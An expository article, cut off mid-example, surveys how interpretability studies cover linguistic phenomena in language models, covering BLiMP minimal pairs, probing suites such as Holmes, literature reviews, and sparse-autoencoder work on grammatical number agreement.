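# Systematic coverage of linguistic phenomena in interpretability studies of language models

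## Linguistic phenomena, contrasting sentences and ways of looking inside a model

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its output. For language models, the networks behind chatbots, part of this research examines how a model represents linguistic phenomena, which are describable patterns of a language, such as the difference between a singular and a plural subject or between a blunt request and a polite one. English alone has far more phenomena than a single experiment can cover, and most researchers have studied one or a handful at a time. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) objected in *BLiMP* that the experiments of the time applied different metrics to small sets of phenomena, which left little room for general conclusions. Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) raised a similar objection in *LinguaLens* to research on models' internals. Systematic coverage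 is the attempt to study many phenomena, and where possible several languages and models, with one procedure so that the results are comparable.

### Levels of linguistic description

Linguists sort phenomena by level. Morphology concerns the form of words. For example, the past tense of "break" is "broke" and its participle is "broken", so "Aaron broken the unicycle" is wrong. Syntax concerns how words combine into phrases and sentences, and its most studied example is subject-verb agreement ("The cats annoy Tim", never "The cats annoys Tim"). Semantics concerns meaning, and Jing and colleagues place similes such as "Her eyes shine like stars" at this level. Pragmatics concerns what a speaker does with a sentence in a situation, such as softening "Please sit down" to "Would you please sit down".

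Form and meaning interact at the syntax-semantics interface, as in binding. In "Carlos said that Lori helped him", the pronoun can refer to Carlos, but "himself" would be unacceptable there because a reflexive needs a closer antecedent. Negative polarity items such as "ever" and "any" need a suitable environment, typically a negation, so "The truck hasn't ever tipped over" is acceptable but "The truck has ever tipped over" is not. Quantifiers have similar restrictions. "No boy knew fewer than six guys" is acceptable, while "No boy knew at most six guys" is not.

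The boundaries between linguistic categories are partly conventional. According to *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), FlashHolmes, a shortened version of a large suite of probing tests, classifies subject-verb agreement as morphology and has groups for discourse and reasoning but none for pragmatics. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, a systematic review of 337 articles, treat agreement as syntax. They also note that the full suite puts negation under reasoning and negative polarity items under semantics, while they count both as syntactic phenomena. A statement such as "models are better at syntax than at semantics" therefore depends partly on how the phenomena are classified.

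### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward module (often called an MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer, and each coordinate of a hidden state is called a unit.

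Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weighting of the other tokens. In "The sisters of Cheryl bake", one head might carry the plural number of "sisters" forward to the position just before the verb. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) covers seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, which are small by present standards. The smallest, GPT2-XL, has 48 layers with 1,600 units each, or 76,800 units per token and 768,000 values for a ten-token sentence. Mistral-7B has 131,072 units per token. Models have far fewer attention heads than units. The large version of Transformer-XL, one of the models on which Warstadt and colleagues first tested their benchmark, has 288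 heads, 16 in each of its 18 layers.

Models of the GPT family process text from left to right and predict what comes next. BERT and its relatives are bidirectional. They predict a masked word from the context on both sides, so BERT's hidden state for "sisters" can already reflect the verb. The literature calls left-to-right models "causal", but this term is unrelated to causal evidence.

### Three kinds of contrasting sentences

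A hidden state reflects many properties of a text, including its words, length and topic. To isolate one phenomenon, researchers use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in the property under test. They build these pairs in three ways, and the method determines what they can conclude from a difference inside the model.

The oldest practice is to pair an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model's performance is easy to score because one sentence is right and the other wrong. In work on internals, however, the results are ambiguous, because a unit that reacts differently to the two sentences may be responding to the number of the pronoun or to the error itself. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who use such pairs, list as a limitation that grammatical processing involves more than detecting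 violations.

Both sentences can also be grammatical and differ in one property, such as the number of the subject. "The sister of Cheryl" requires "bakes" and "The sisters of Cheryl" requires "bake", while everything else stays the same, including the distracting singular noun next to the verb. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) chose this design for *CausalGym* to study how a model turns a difference in its input into the matching difference in its output, which ungrammatical sentences can't show. They started with SyntaxGym, an older collection whose test suites hold fewer than 50 items each. They kept the two grammatical versions of each item, cut them into aligned regions and recombined the regions across items. This produced enough pairs to train their methods and test them on separate material.

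Many phenomena, though, have no opposite value. A sentence either contains a metaphor or doesn't, so the contrast is between sentences with and without the phenomenon. Jing and colleagues write a sentence that contains the phenomenon and then edit it out, for example by replacing "is eaten" with "eats" to remove the passive. Their rules require the edit to be as small as possible and to preserve the sentence's truth conditions. These requirements can conflict. To make "The apple is eaten by the girl" active without changing its meaning, a writer must also swap the two nouns and drop "by", so the pair differs in word order and length as well as in voice.

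Some examples in *LinguaLens* depart further from the rules. "Her eyes shine" removes the simile's content as well as its form. "I like these books" is paired with the ungrammatical "I like these book", so a contrast meant to show presence against absence becomes one of acceptability. Contrasting presence with absence covers the widest range of phenomena of these designs, but it is also the hardest to do without introducing other differences.

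### How BLiMP works

The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (BLiMP) is the standard source of acceptability contrasts for English, and several of the large studies of model internals draw their sentences from it. It covers 67 phenomena in 12 categories, with 1,000 pairs for each phenomenon. (Warstadt and colleagues call the 67 "paradigms" and the 12 "phenomena".) The examples below are theirs, with the acceptable version before the slash.

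| Category | Phenomena | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves / herself. |
| Argument structure | 9 | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark. |
| Binding | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself. |
| Control and raising | 5 | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping. |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs. |
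| Ellipsis | 2 | Anne's doctor cleans one important book and Stacey cleans a few. / Anne's doctor cleans one book and Stacey cleans a few important. |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 7 | Brett knew what / that many waiters find. |
| Irregular forms | 2 | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle. |
| Island effects | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? |
| Negative polarity items | 7 | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over. |
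| Quantifiers | 4 | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys. |
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla. |

Linguists wrote a template for each phenomenon, and a script filled the slots from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items, each labeled for its grammatical and semantic properties. The two sentences of a pair contain the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one. Warstadt and colleagues then had 20 people judge five pairs from every phenomenon. The majority vote matched the intended answer in 96.4% of cases. Individual raters matched it in 88.6%, and researchers use this figure as the human score when they compare models with people.

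Scoring needs no training. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, or in logarithms:

log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + …

The model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and random guessing gives 50%.

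Full-sentence scoring can mislead on a single pair. "Are numerous" is a much more likely sequence than "is numerous", so a model may favour "The cats are numerous" even if it rates "are" no more likely than "is" directly after "The cats". A stricter method compares only the probability of the critical word after a shared beginning. Warstadt and colleagues found that the methods give broadly similar overall results but differ on particular phenomena. For example, Transformer-XL did much worse on subject-verb agreement with full sentences than with the critical word alone. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses log-probability per token, which can change which sentence scores higher when the tokenizer splits the two sentences into different numbers of tokens. BLiMP scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same scoring rule.

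The templates also cover only part of what the category names describe. The binding pairs illustrate only the rule for reflexives, because the format cannot mark which noun a pronoun refers to. The ellipsis pairs cover a few special cases in which both sentences are equally long. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) adds that the templates often produce implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues concede the implausibility ("Sam ran around some glaciers") and reply that it affects both members of a pair equally. That is a fair answer on implausibility, but it doesn't address the lack of variety. When a thousand pairs share a sentence structure, a unit that seems to respond to the phenomenon may be responding to that structure instead.

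### Behavioural, probing and mechanistic methods

Graichen and colleagues divide the field's methods into three families. All three can be applied to the sentence "The sisters of Cheryl bake".

A behavioural test measures only a model's output. For example, a researcher gives the model "The sisters of Cheryl" and compares the probabilities of "bake" and "bakes". If "bake" is more probable here and in many similar sentences, despite the singular name beside the verb, the model handles this kind of agreement. The test does not show where or how it does so.

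In probing, the researcher collects many sentence beginnings, half with a singular subject and half with a plural one, and stores the hidden state at the last token before the verb, here "Cheryl", at a chosen layer. She then trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the subject's number from that hidden state. A common form is p(plural) = σ(w · h + b), where h is the hidden state, w and b are learned, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. High accuracy on sentences with new nouns means that the hidden state at "Cheryl" encodes the number of "sisters" in a form the probe can read. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark from which FlashHolmes derives, is based entirely on such classifiers. But a probe can recover information that the model never uses, which Graichen and colleagues call the main weakness of probing on its own.

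Mechanistic methods study a model's inner workings, where possible by intervention, which means changing an internal value during a run. For example, the researcher runs the model on "The sister of Cheryl", saves part of the hidden state at some layer, and writes it over the corresponding part in a run on "The sisters of Cheryl". If the model now favours "bakes" over "bake", the replaced part encoded the subject's number and the model used it. The size of the part matters, because overwriting an entire hidden state just before the output proves little, since by then it contains the answer.

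Ablation is a blunter intervention that removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its mean. A drop in accuracy afterwards might reflect general damage to the model, so Kryvosheieva and colleagues also ablated random sets of the same number of units for comparison. Other mechanistic researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the model's computation that reproduces its behaviour on one task. Some use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary.

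Graichen and colleagues call any study of a model's internal dynamics "mechanistic", even if it only observes them, so the label does not guarantee causal evidence. Their example of a causal result is Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà's work on subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà pushed the model's internal values for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones, the predicted Spanish verb switched between singular and plural.

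### Four axes of coverage

Coverage is how much of the possible range a study or a literature examines. Its four axes are phenomena, languages, models, and whether the evidence is causal.

A long list of phenomena can still be narrow, because studies divide phenomena more or less finely. Agreement accounts for 16 of the 67 phenomena in BLiMP, whereas Graichen and colleagues have a single category for agreement and related matters among their 11. Translated English tests miss phenomena that English lacks. For example, Chinese numerals and determiners attach to nouns through classifiers that must suit the noun in meaning, and Russian past-tense verbs agree with their subjects in gender. Coverage of models also matters, since they differ in size, in training languages and in whether they read in one direction or both. Causal evidence has to be counted separately for each phenomenon, since a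 successful intervention on agreement does not test binding.

Few studies combine causal evidence with broad coverage of phenomena, languages and models. Ferrando and Costa-jussà have causal evidence in two languages, but for one phenomenon in one model. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated units for all 67 English phenomena in seven models. For Russian and Chinese, they used one model, Gemma, and compared which units respond to which phenomena.

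## What published studies cover, and what a single-phenomenon study cannot show

Graichen and colleagues give the most thorough count of what this research has covered, based on work on syntax in transformers up to 31 July 2025. They define syntax broadly, from parts of speech to the syntax-semantics interface.

The review found 636 candidates by searching Google Scholar for terms about syntactic knowledge combined with terms for language models, and by tracing the works that six earlier reviews cite and the works that cite them. It excluded studies of other architectures, studies that never test syntax, surveys and position papers, and anything that was neither a published paper nor an archived preprint. The remaining 337 articles contain more than 3,000 individual results.

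For every article, they recorded 26 variables, such as the models, languages, phenomena and methods. They did most of this by hand and used NotebookLM and ChatGPT to help with the rest. In a manual check of 50 papers, the AI-assisted entries scored 97% on test materials and 93% on method names, so clerical error is probably a small problem.

### English, BERT and agreement

Of the articles, 91% test English and 69% test only English. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Graichen and colleagues attribute this to BERT's early release, strong performance and suitability for many research questions. Much of the evidence about "language models" comes from bidirectional models rather than the left-to-right models behind chatbots. Only 13% of the studies compare the two types.

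Coverage of phenomena is just as uneven. Most studies examine parts of speech, agreement, or sentence structure (which words depend on which, and which words form phrases). Existing software can label most of these automatically, at least in English, so test material is easy to produce. Binding, negation, ellipsis and filler-gap dependencies receive far less attention. Most of the articles (62%) cover only one of the review's 11 categories, and another 24% cover two.

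The 62% figure needs correcting because one of the 11 categories is "benchmarks", so a study that runs all 67 phenomena of BLiMP and reports a single average can count as a one-category study. But only 42 of the 337 articles use a benchmark. Even if all 42 are in the one-category group, about half of the articles still examine only one kind of phenomenon. The categories are also broad. Argument structure, for example, includes both passives and relative clauses.

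Causal evidence is even scarcer. About 64 studies use interventions, while the other 81% are only observational. Graichen and colleagues classify 140 articles as mechanistic, so more than half of those contain no intervention.

### What models get right on BLiMP

BLiMP allows the cleanest comparison in the review because everyone who uses it tests the same sentences. Average accuracy across the 25 papers with usable English scores is 72%, where guessing would score 50%. That average combines large models with very small ones such as MiniBERT, so it summarizes the published results, not what a current model can do.

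Only 11 of the 25 papers give complete or partial results by category. The other 14 publish just the average, which discards the information that makes the benchmark useful for a question about coverage. From the 11, Graichen and colleagues could still compute medians over at least 31 results per category:

| Median accuracy | Categories |
|---|---|
| Above 85% | Anaphor agreement, determiner-noun agreement, subject-verb agreement |
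| Below 75% | Binding, argument structure, negative polarity items, control and raising, quantifiers, island effects |

Models do worst on quantifiers and island effects. Ellipsis is an exception among phenomena at the syntax-semantics interface, since several models match or beat people on it. Graichen and colleagues suspect this is because BLiMP tests only a few special cases of ellipsis, in which the errors may be easy to detect.

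Model scores vary widely within each category. RoBERTa-large, a later relative of BERT and the best model with complete results, reaches or exceeds the human score in 7 of the 11 categories in the comparison. A low median therefore means that the typical model in this literature handles a phenomenon poorly, not that transformers can't handle it.

### Why the studies of internals don't add up

Studies of model internals have no shared measure of this kind, so Graichen and colleagues recorded each paper's claims. Of 147 probing studies, 85% report recovering syntactic information from the model. Of the 140 mechanistic papers, 79% report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge.

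Both figures are shares of papers, so they don't measure how many phenomena a model represents, or how well. Positive results are also easier to publish, as Graichen and colleagues acknowledge, and a researcher who looks for a circuit for island effects and finds none may never write the paper. Researchers also judge success by different standards, and even "syntactic knowledge" means different things in different papers.

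Another reason for caution is that the reported success rates hardly differ between phenomena, although accuracy on BLiMP differs a lot. Graichen and colleagues think this mismatch further supports their doubts about probing. They leave the question open for mechanistic work because so few papers deal with the interface phenomena.

They had also wanted to say which mechanisms the papers describe. That would require groups of papers that apply the same method to the same phenomenon, and the groups were too small and too varied to compare. If 140 papers were spread evenly over 11 categories and, say, five methods, each combination would have two or three papers, before anyone separated them by language or model. If two papers ablated attention heads for binding, one in BERT and one in GPT-2, and disagreed, nobody could tell whether the model, the sentences or the definition of binding made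 the difference.

### Two reviews with different boundaries

López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, review 160 works on syntax, morphology, lexical semantics and discourse. Unlike Graichen and colleagues, they include only studies that look inside a model, so they leave out behavioural results such as BLiMP scores. They also exclude fine-tuned models and chatbots.

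Their search for papers from 2018 to October 2024 returned about 5,580 articles, too many to read. They dropped those with fewer than three citations and kept the ones Google Scholar ranked highest for each year, which left 876. Two annotators then judged whether each article dealt with linguistic knowledge inside a pre-trained model. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56. Such moderate agreement on so basic a question suggests that the boundaries of the field are unclear. The citation threshold also biases the sample against papers on rare constructions or small languages, which have fewer potential readers to cite them.

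López-Otal and colleagues, who call their work a systematic review, complain that the typical paper reports on one phenomenon, such as subject-verb agreement, and that papers covering many phenomena do so for few languages or very few models. Graichen and colleagues make the same complaint, although they class the López-Otal review as narrative, meaning that it rests more on interpretation than on counts.

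The more recent survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, attempts the synthesis of mechanisms that Graichen and colleagues put off. It concludes that models reuse low-level operations across tasks rather than keeping a separate module for each phenomenon. Much of the support comes from subject-verb agreement and from indirect object identification, a task in which the model must identify who receives something in a sentence with two names. This is a narrow base for a claim about language in general. The survey also warns that most of the research concerns English or other languages with plentiful data, and that artificial prompts may make the findings look more significant than they are.

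### One phenomenon in depth

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* describes the evidence that would fully establish how a model handles a single phenomenon. For subject-verb agreement, the model must prefer the correct verb form, an intervention must show that particular components carry the subject's grammatical number, and the same pathway must still work with new words and distracting nouns. The researcher must also rule out simpler explanations, such as the frequency of particular word sequences.

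Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, meet much of that standard for English number agreement. They mainly studied Pythia-70m, an open six-layer model with 70 million parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on its components and looked for features that control whether the next verb is singular or plural.

Measuring the model's preference was harder than it sounds. Comparing "is" with "are" would mix number with other matters, because these verbs also introduce forms such as "is running". Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore used 367 verbs. In outline, their measure is

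preference = sum over all verbs of weight × ln( P(singular form) / P(plural form) )

where unlikely verbs get less weight. They also reduced the score of any intervention that changed the overall probability of producing a verb.

They then took pairs such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park" and kept the SAE features whose values barely overlapped between singular and plural subjects. To test one of these, they gave the plural sentence the value from the singular sentence and calculated

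strength = (preference after the swap − preference in the plural sentence) / (preference in the singular sentence − preference in the plural sentence)

A strength of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means the model now favours singular verbs as much as it does in the singular sentence. They also ran the opposite swap.

The study found SAE features that mark plural nouns but none that mark singular ones in three of its four sets of sentences. The exception was a set of longer sentences. Singular appears to be the default in Pythia-70m, since an SAE feature near the output favours singular verbs unless a plural subject suppresses it.

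How a model carries grammatical number to the verb depends on the sentence. In "The boys that the mother …", the next verb must agree with "mother", the last word, so the model doesn't need attention to retrieve the number. In "The dogs that the woman sees …", the next verb must agree with "dogs", which is further back, and the model carries the number along two routes. One goes directly from "dogs" to the last word. The other goes through "that", the word right after "dogs", and leaves a plural signal on all the words of the clause in between.

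This second route explains a known kind of error. In "The lawyers that the minister …", the next verb should be singular, but the leftover plural signal from "lawyers" pushes the model towards a plural. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the signal from the last word, much of this effect disappeared. The corresponding singular signal is weaker, which probably explains why "The lawyer that the ministers …" causes less trouble. A behavioural test can show this difference but not its cause.

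The close study of agreement also showed that intervening on a component can change the output even if the model does not normally rely on that component. When Solinsky and Pakhomov inserted one SAE feature at the end of sentences with a distant subject, it strongly promoted plural verbs. This effect would usually count as causal evidence that the feature is part of the agreement mechanism. In runs without the intervention, however, the feature's value followed the grammatical number of the nearer noun, so the model does not use it for agreement with the distant subject.

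### From number to the rest of grammar

Even if this account of Pythia-70m is right in every detail, it reveals little about binding. The number circuit starts from a property of a single word. "Dogs" is plural by itself, and the model's initial vector for the word already carries that information. There is no such starting point for judging whether "himself" or "ever" is acceptable, because that depends on other words in the sentence.

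The BLiMP medians point the same way, since good performance on agreement often goes with mediocre performance on quantifiers. But Graichen and colleagues also report a result in favour of generalising. They ranked the models separately for each category and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average rank correlation between categories was about 0.58. If no models are tied, two categories rank a given pair of models in the same order about 79% of the time. The correlation between argument structure and control/raising was 0.82, while quantifiers correlated only weakly to moderately with the other categories. Graichen and colleagues interpret these correlations as a sign of general syntactic ability.

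Similar model rankings across phenomena don't establish a shared mechanism. Models with more parameters and more training text tend to do better on every phenomenon, and this alone would make the rankings similar even if each phenomenon had its own circuit. Agreement scores help predict which of two models is better at binding, but they don't show how either model handles it.

A researcher has to test the same components on several phenomena to find out whether a mechanism serves grammar in general or only agreement. Solinsky and Pakhomov measured only verb forms, so their results do not show whether the plural signal also helps the model choose between "themselves" and "herself". Even "the agreement circuit" is too simple a description, because the routes differ between sentence types.

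To produce the right verb, the model must pick out the subject among the earlier nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov could not explain this step, which is the one most likely to be shared with other phenomena. Attention heads weight earlier words by comparing two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, so the researchers searched these vectors for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that identifies subjects. They took an attention head that carries much of the information about grammatical number and removed each of 1,024 SAE features in turn. About 11.0% of the removals cut the connection between the plural noun and the plural verb by more than half. Removing random directions did so in 11.6% of cases. Because the SAE features did no better than random directions, they abandoned this part of the analysis.

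### Other languages and other models

Solinsky and Pakhomov describe the SAE features that select verb forms as translinguistic. Their evidence is a list of the tokens that one plural SAE feature promotes most. The list is mostly English verbs, but it also contains "são" and "sont", Portuguese and French for "are", and "hanno", Italian for "have". This is worth following up, but they ran no test on sentences in those languages. The three tokens are also translations of the most common English verbs on the list, so the overlap could reflect shared meaning as much as shared grammar.

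The singular default might not carry over to Italian either. An English plural usually adds an ending to the singular, whereas Italian replaces one ending with another, as in "libro" and "libri". English data can't show whether a model treats the singular as the default in Italian. In the wider literature, accuracy is lower for languages with less digital text. Graichen and colleagues add that scores vary enormously between languages, and suspect that differences in test material are a main cause. One study may test an easy case, such as a determiner next to its noun, while another tests agreement over a long distance.

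The evidence on grammatical number in other models is better but incomplete. Solinsky and Pakhomov repeated part of their analysis on Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.1-8b, which have about two and eight billion parameters. They examined only the initial word vectors and did not trace the full circuits. The table gives the strength of the leading plural SAE feature in each model. The first value is for turning a plural sentence singular, and the second is for turning a singular sentence plural.

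| Sentence type | Pythia-70m | Gemma-2-2b | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs in the park … | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| The dogs that the woman sees … | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.69 |
| The boys that the mother … | 0.74 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

All three models have a prominent plural SAE feature in their word vectors, but the imbalance between removing and adding the plural signal is not consistent across them. Removing it has the larger effect in Pythia and Gemma, while adding it has the larger effect in Llama. The two larger models also need fewer SAE features to mark number, which Solinsky and Pakhomov find encouraging for work on bigger models. However, the shortcut they used to find candidates in Pythia failed on both of these models, so they had to test every SAE feature in the word vectors individually.

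Conclusions from BERT are even harder to transfer because it was trained on a different task. In the regression by Graichen and colleagues, left-to-right models score about nine points lower on BLiMP than bidirectional models trained on the same amount of text. Their review includes no bidirectional models above a billion parameters or 30 billion training tokens, so it is unclear from this literature whether the difference persists at larger scales.

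### Why narrow studies leave a biased picture

Researchers could each study one phenomenon and combine their results later, so no single study would have to cover everything. This could work if the studies shared models, methods and definitions, but they would then amount to one broad study with many contributors. The failed synthesis of the 140 mechanistic papers is the best evidence that this has not happened so far.

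Researchers have also favoured phenomena that are easy to test. Agreement, the most popular of these, is where models score best. Interface phenomena are understudied, and models tend to do worse on them. Anyone who extrapolates from the typical study to the rest of the language will therefore probably overestimate how well models handle it. How much is hard to say without more studies of the neglected phenomena.

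The gaps also aren't evidence that models lack the corresponding mechanisms. If no paper describes a mechanism for quantifiers, models may have none, researchers may have looked for one and not published the failure, or nobody may have looked. A count of papers can't distinguish these explanations. A study that applies one procedure to a fixed list of phenomena can rule out the last explanation, and it can also rule out the second if it reports every result.

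### The case for narrow studies

Graichen and colleagues do not regard a focus on one phenomenon as a flaw in itself, since no single test settles whether a model has syntactic competence. Some questions also need only one good example. One well-supported circuit for agreement is enough to refute the claim that language models only repeat memorised word sequences, regardless of the results for binding.

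Studying one phenomenon in depth also protects against errors that a broad study could easily make. Solinsky and Pakhomov needed hundreds of verbs, several sentence types and a check on undisturbed runs to tell the working parts of the mechanism from the false lead. One of their plural SAE features responded mainly to nouns for people and groups of people, such as "women" and "teachers". If they had tested only one type of sentence and a few nouns, they could have mistaken it for a general plural marker. A researcher studying 60 phenomena will rarely have time for such checks on each.

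Narrow studies can make broad ones more reliable by providing cases with a known answer. Researchers can test a method on number agreement in Pythia-70m to see whether it finds the plural signal and rejects the false lead before they trust it on phenomena that nobody has studied closely.

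## Probing many phenomena with classifiers

Probing takes little compute once a researcher has stored a model's hidden states. The same procedure works for tense, metaphor or negation, if someone has labelled the sentences. Waldis and colleagues used this procedure to build Holmes, a suite of 208 English datasets on 66 phenomena, and ran it on 59 models. They first reviewed 274 probing studies and found that only three models had been tested on more than a fifth of the known tasks.

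### What Holmes contains

| Group | Datasets | Examples of what the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | Whether a sentence breaks subject-verb agreement |
| Syntax | 75 | A word's part of speech; the depth of the sentence's phrase structure |
| Semantics | 67 | The tense of the main clause; whether an expression is metaphorical |
| Reasoning | 19 | Whether a text contains a negation, and which words it affects |
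| Discourse | 28 | How two passages relate, for example whether one concludes the other |

Nearly all of this material comes from existing collections. Waldis and colleagues turned the 67 phenomena of BLiMP, and 21 sets from a similar collection called Zorro, into tasks where the probe labels a single sentence as acceptable or unacceptable. These 88 datasets make up 42% of the suite, so BLiMP's repetitive sentence templates carry over into a large part of it.

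Holmes's count of 66 phenomena is not comparable with BLiMP's 67 because, for example, Holmes counts island effects as one phenomenon and BLiMP counts them as eight. Holmes also takes some of its group labels from earlier work. It classes the tense of the main clause as semantics because an earlier study did, although Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that a test of wrongly formed tenses would belong to syntax.

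### Training the probes and catching memorisation

For each dataset, Waldis and colleagues run the text through the unmodified model and keep the last layer's hidden states. If the label concerns one word, they use that word's hidden state. If it concerns a phrase or a sentence, they average the hidden states of its tokens. They train a linear probe on 70% of the examples, use 10% to choose the best round of training, and test on the remaining 20%. They repeat this five times from different random starting points.

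The score for most datasets is macro F1. A label's F1 combines how many of the probe's predictions of that label are right and how many of the label's true cases the probe finds. Macro F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones. For numerical labels, the score is the correlation between predicted and true values.

A hidden state has hundreds or thousands of units, so even a linear probe can latch onto accidental patterns. To measure this, Waldis and colleagues train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and compute

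selectivity = F1 with the true labels − F1 with the random labels

A probe that scores 0.80 on the real task and 0.50 on the random one has a selectivity of 0.30. If it scored 0.75 on the random task, most of its success could come from memorisation. The average selectivity in Holmes is 0.31.

A second check measures how much the probe compresses the labels. It divides the number of bits needed to write down the labels without the hidden states by the number needed with them. A thousand yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits, so if the hidden states reduce this to 500, the compression is 2. The average in Holmes is 1.9, and datasets with higher scores also tend to have higher compression and selectivity.

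To save computing time, however, Waldis and colleagues calculated selectivity only for models of 10 to 200 million parameters. This leaves the larger models unchecked, where memorisation is a greater risk because hidden states usually have more units, which gives the probe more weights to memorise with.

They rank the models by mean winning rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. This puts datasets with very different score ranges on one scale. But the measure is relative, so a winning rate of 60% doesn't measure how well the model encodes any phenomenon.

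### Size, architecture and instruction tuning

FLAN-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model from Google, ranks first overall, but other models lead in some of the five groups. On average, probes score higher on morphology and syntax than on semantics, reasoning and discourse. Waldis and colleagues suggest that morphology and syntax depend mostly on neighbouring words, while a rhetorical relation can connect distant parts of a text.

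The comparison between groups is not very reliable because the tasks differ. All the morphology datasets are two-way choices, in which guessing gives about 0.5, whereas part-of-speech tasks have many labels and typical scores of around 0.3. Comparisons between models on the same datasets are more reliable.

Larger models do better in both of the model families that Waldis and colleagues examined. The winning rate rises from about 20% in the smallest Pythia models to 60% in the largest, and from about 40% to 70% in Google's T5 family. Performance on morphology and syntax improves abruptly once Pythia exceeds half a billion parameters and T5 exceeds one billion, while performance on the other three groups improves more steadily.

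Architecture also matters. Among models of up to 220 million parameters, the five bidirectional ones have a winning rate of 52% and the six left-to-right ones 21%. For the most common words, such as "the", probes predict the part of speech more reliably from BERT than from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. Waldis and colleagues attribute this to Llama-2's lack of access to the words that follow. When a left-to-right model reads "the" at the start of a sentence, it has not seen any other words in that sentence.

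The gap may also depend on the choice of layer. A left-to-right model has to predict the next word from its last layer, so that layer is a poor source of information about the current word. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, found that sentence structure is usually easiest to read from the first half of a model's layers. Waldis and colleagues list their use of only the last layer as a limitation. The size of the architecture effect will remain uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with each model's best layer.

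Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Across 11 comparisons between a tuned model and its original, the winning rate rose by an average of 10% for morphology, 5% for syntax and 4% for reasoning, but fell by 3% for semantics and 1% for discourse. Waldis and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models better at mimicking language than at understanding it, but the individual results are too scattered to support this. The changes range from −13% for one 13-billion-parameter model to +6% for FLAN-UL2 in semantics, and from −8% to +41% in morphology.

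### FlashHolmes

Running all of Holmes on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about six GPU-days to compute the hidden states and two more days to train the probes. FlashHolmes omits the 18 datasets that require a licence and uses 1/32 of the training examples. This cuts the computation to about 3%, from eight days to roughly six hours.

With 95% confidence, a model's rank on FlashHolmes lies within about 1.5 places of its rank on the full suite, which is accurate enough to place a new model among the others. Using half of the training examples would reduce this margin to 0.9 places, and using 1/512 would raise it to 2.6. Waldis and colleagues validated the overall ranking, though, so scores for individual phenomena may be less stable.

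### Mass-mean probing

Holmes trains a new probe for every dataset, so it can't show whether a model encodes different phenomena in the same way. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, fit a probe on one set of sentences and apply it unchanged to others to test whether hidden states separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, whatever the error.

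Their method is mass-mean probing, one of the simplest forms of probe. Let μ1 be the average hidden state of the grammatical sentences and μ0 that of the ungrammatical ones. The probe is the difference between them, and it gives a new hidden state x a score between 0 and 1:

θ = μ1 − μ0

score = σ(θᵀx)

Here θᵀx multiplies the two vectors unit by unit and adds up the products, and σ is the same squashing function as in an ordinary probe. A sentence counts as grammatical if its score is above 0.5, which is equivalent to θᵀx > 0. Li and Kim usually use the last layer's hidden state at the final punctuation mark. Before fitting the probe, they subtract the average hidden state for that token, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark.

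Suppose hidden states had only two units. Two grammatical sentences give (2, 3) and (4, 1) at the full stop, and two ungrammatical ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0). The average of all four is (2, 1.5). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1.5) and (2, −0.5) for the grammatical sentences and (−2, 0.5) and (0, −1.5) for the ungrammatical ones. The class means are μ1 = (1, 0.5) and μ0 = (−1, −0.5), so θ = μ1 − μ0 = (2, 1).

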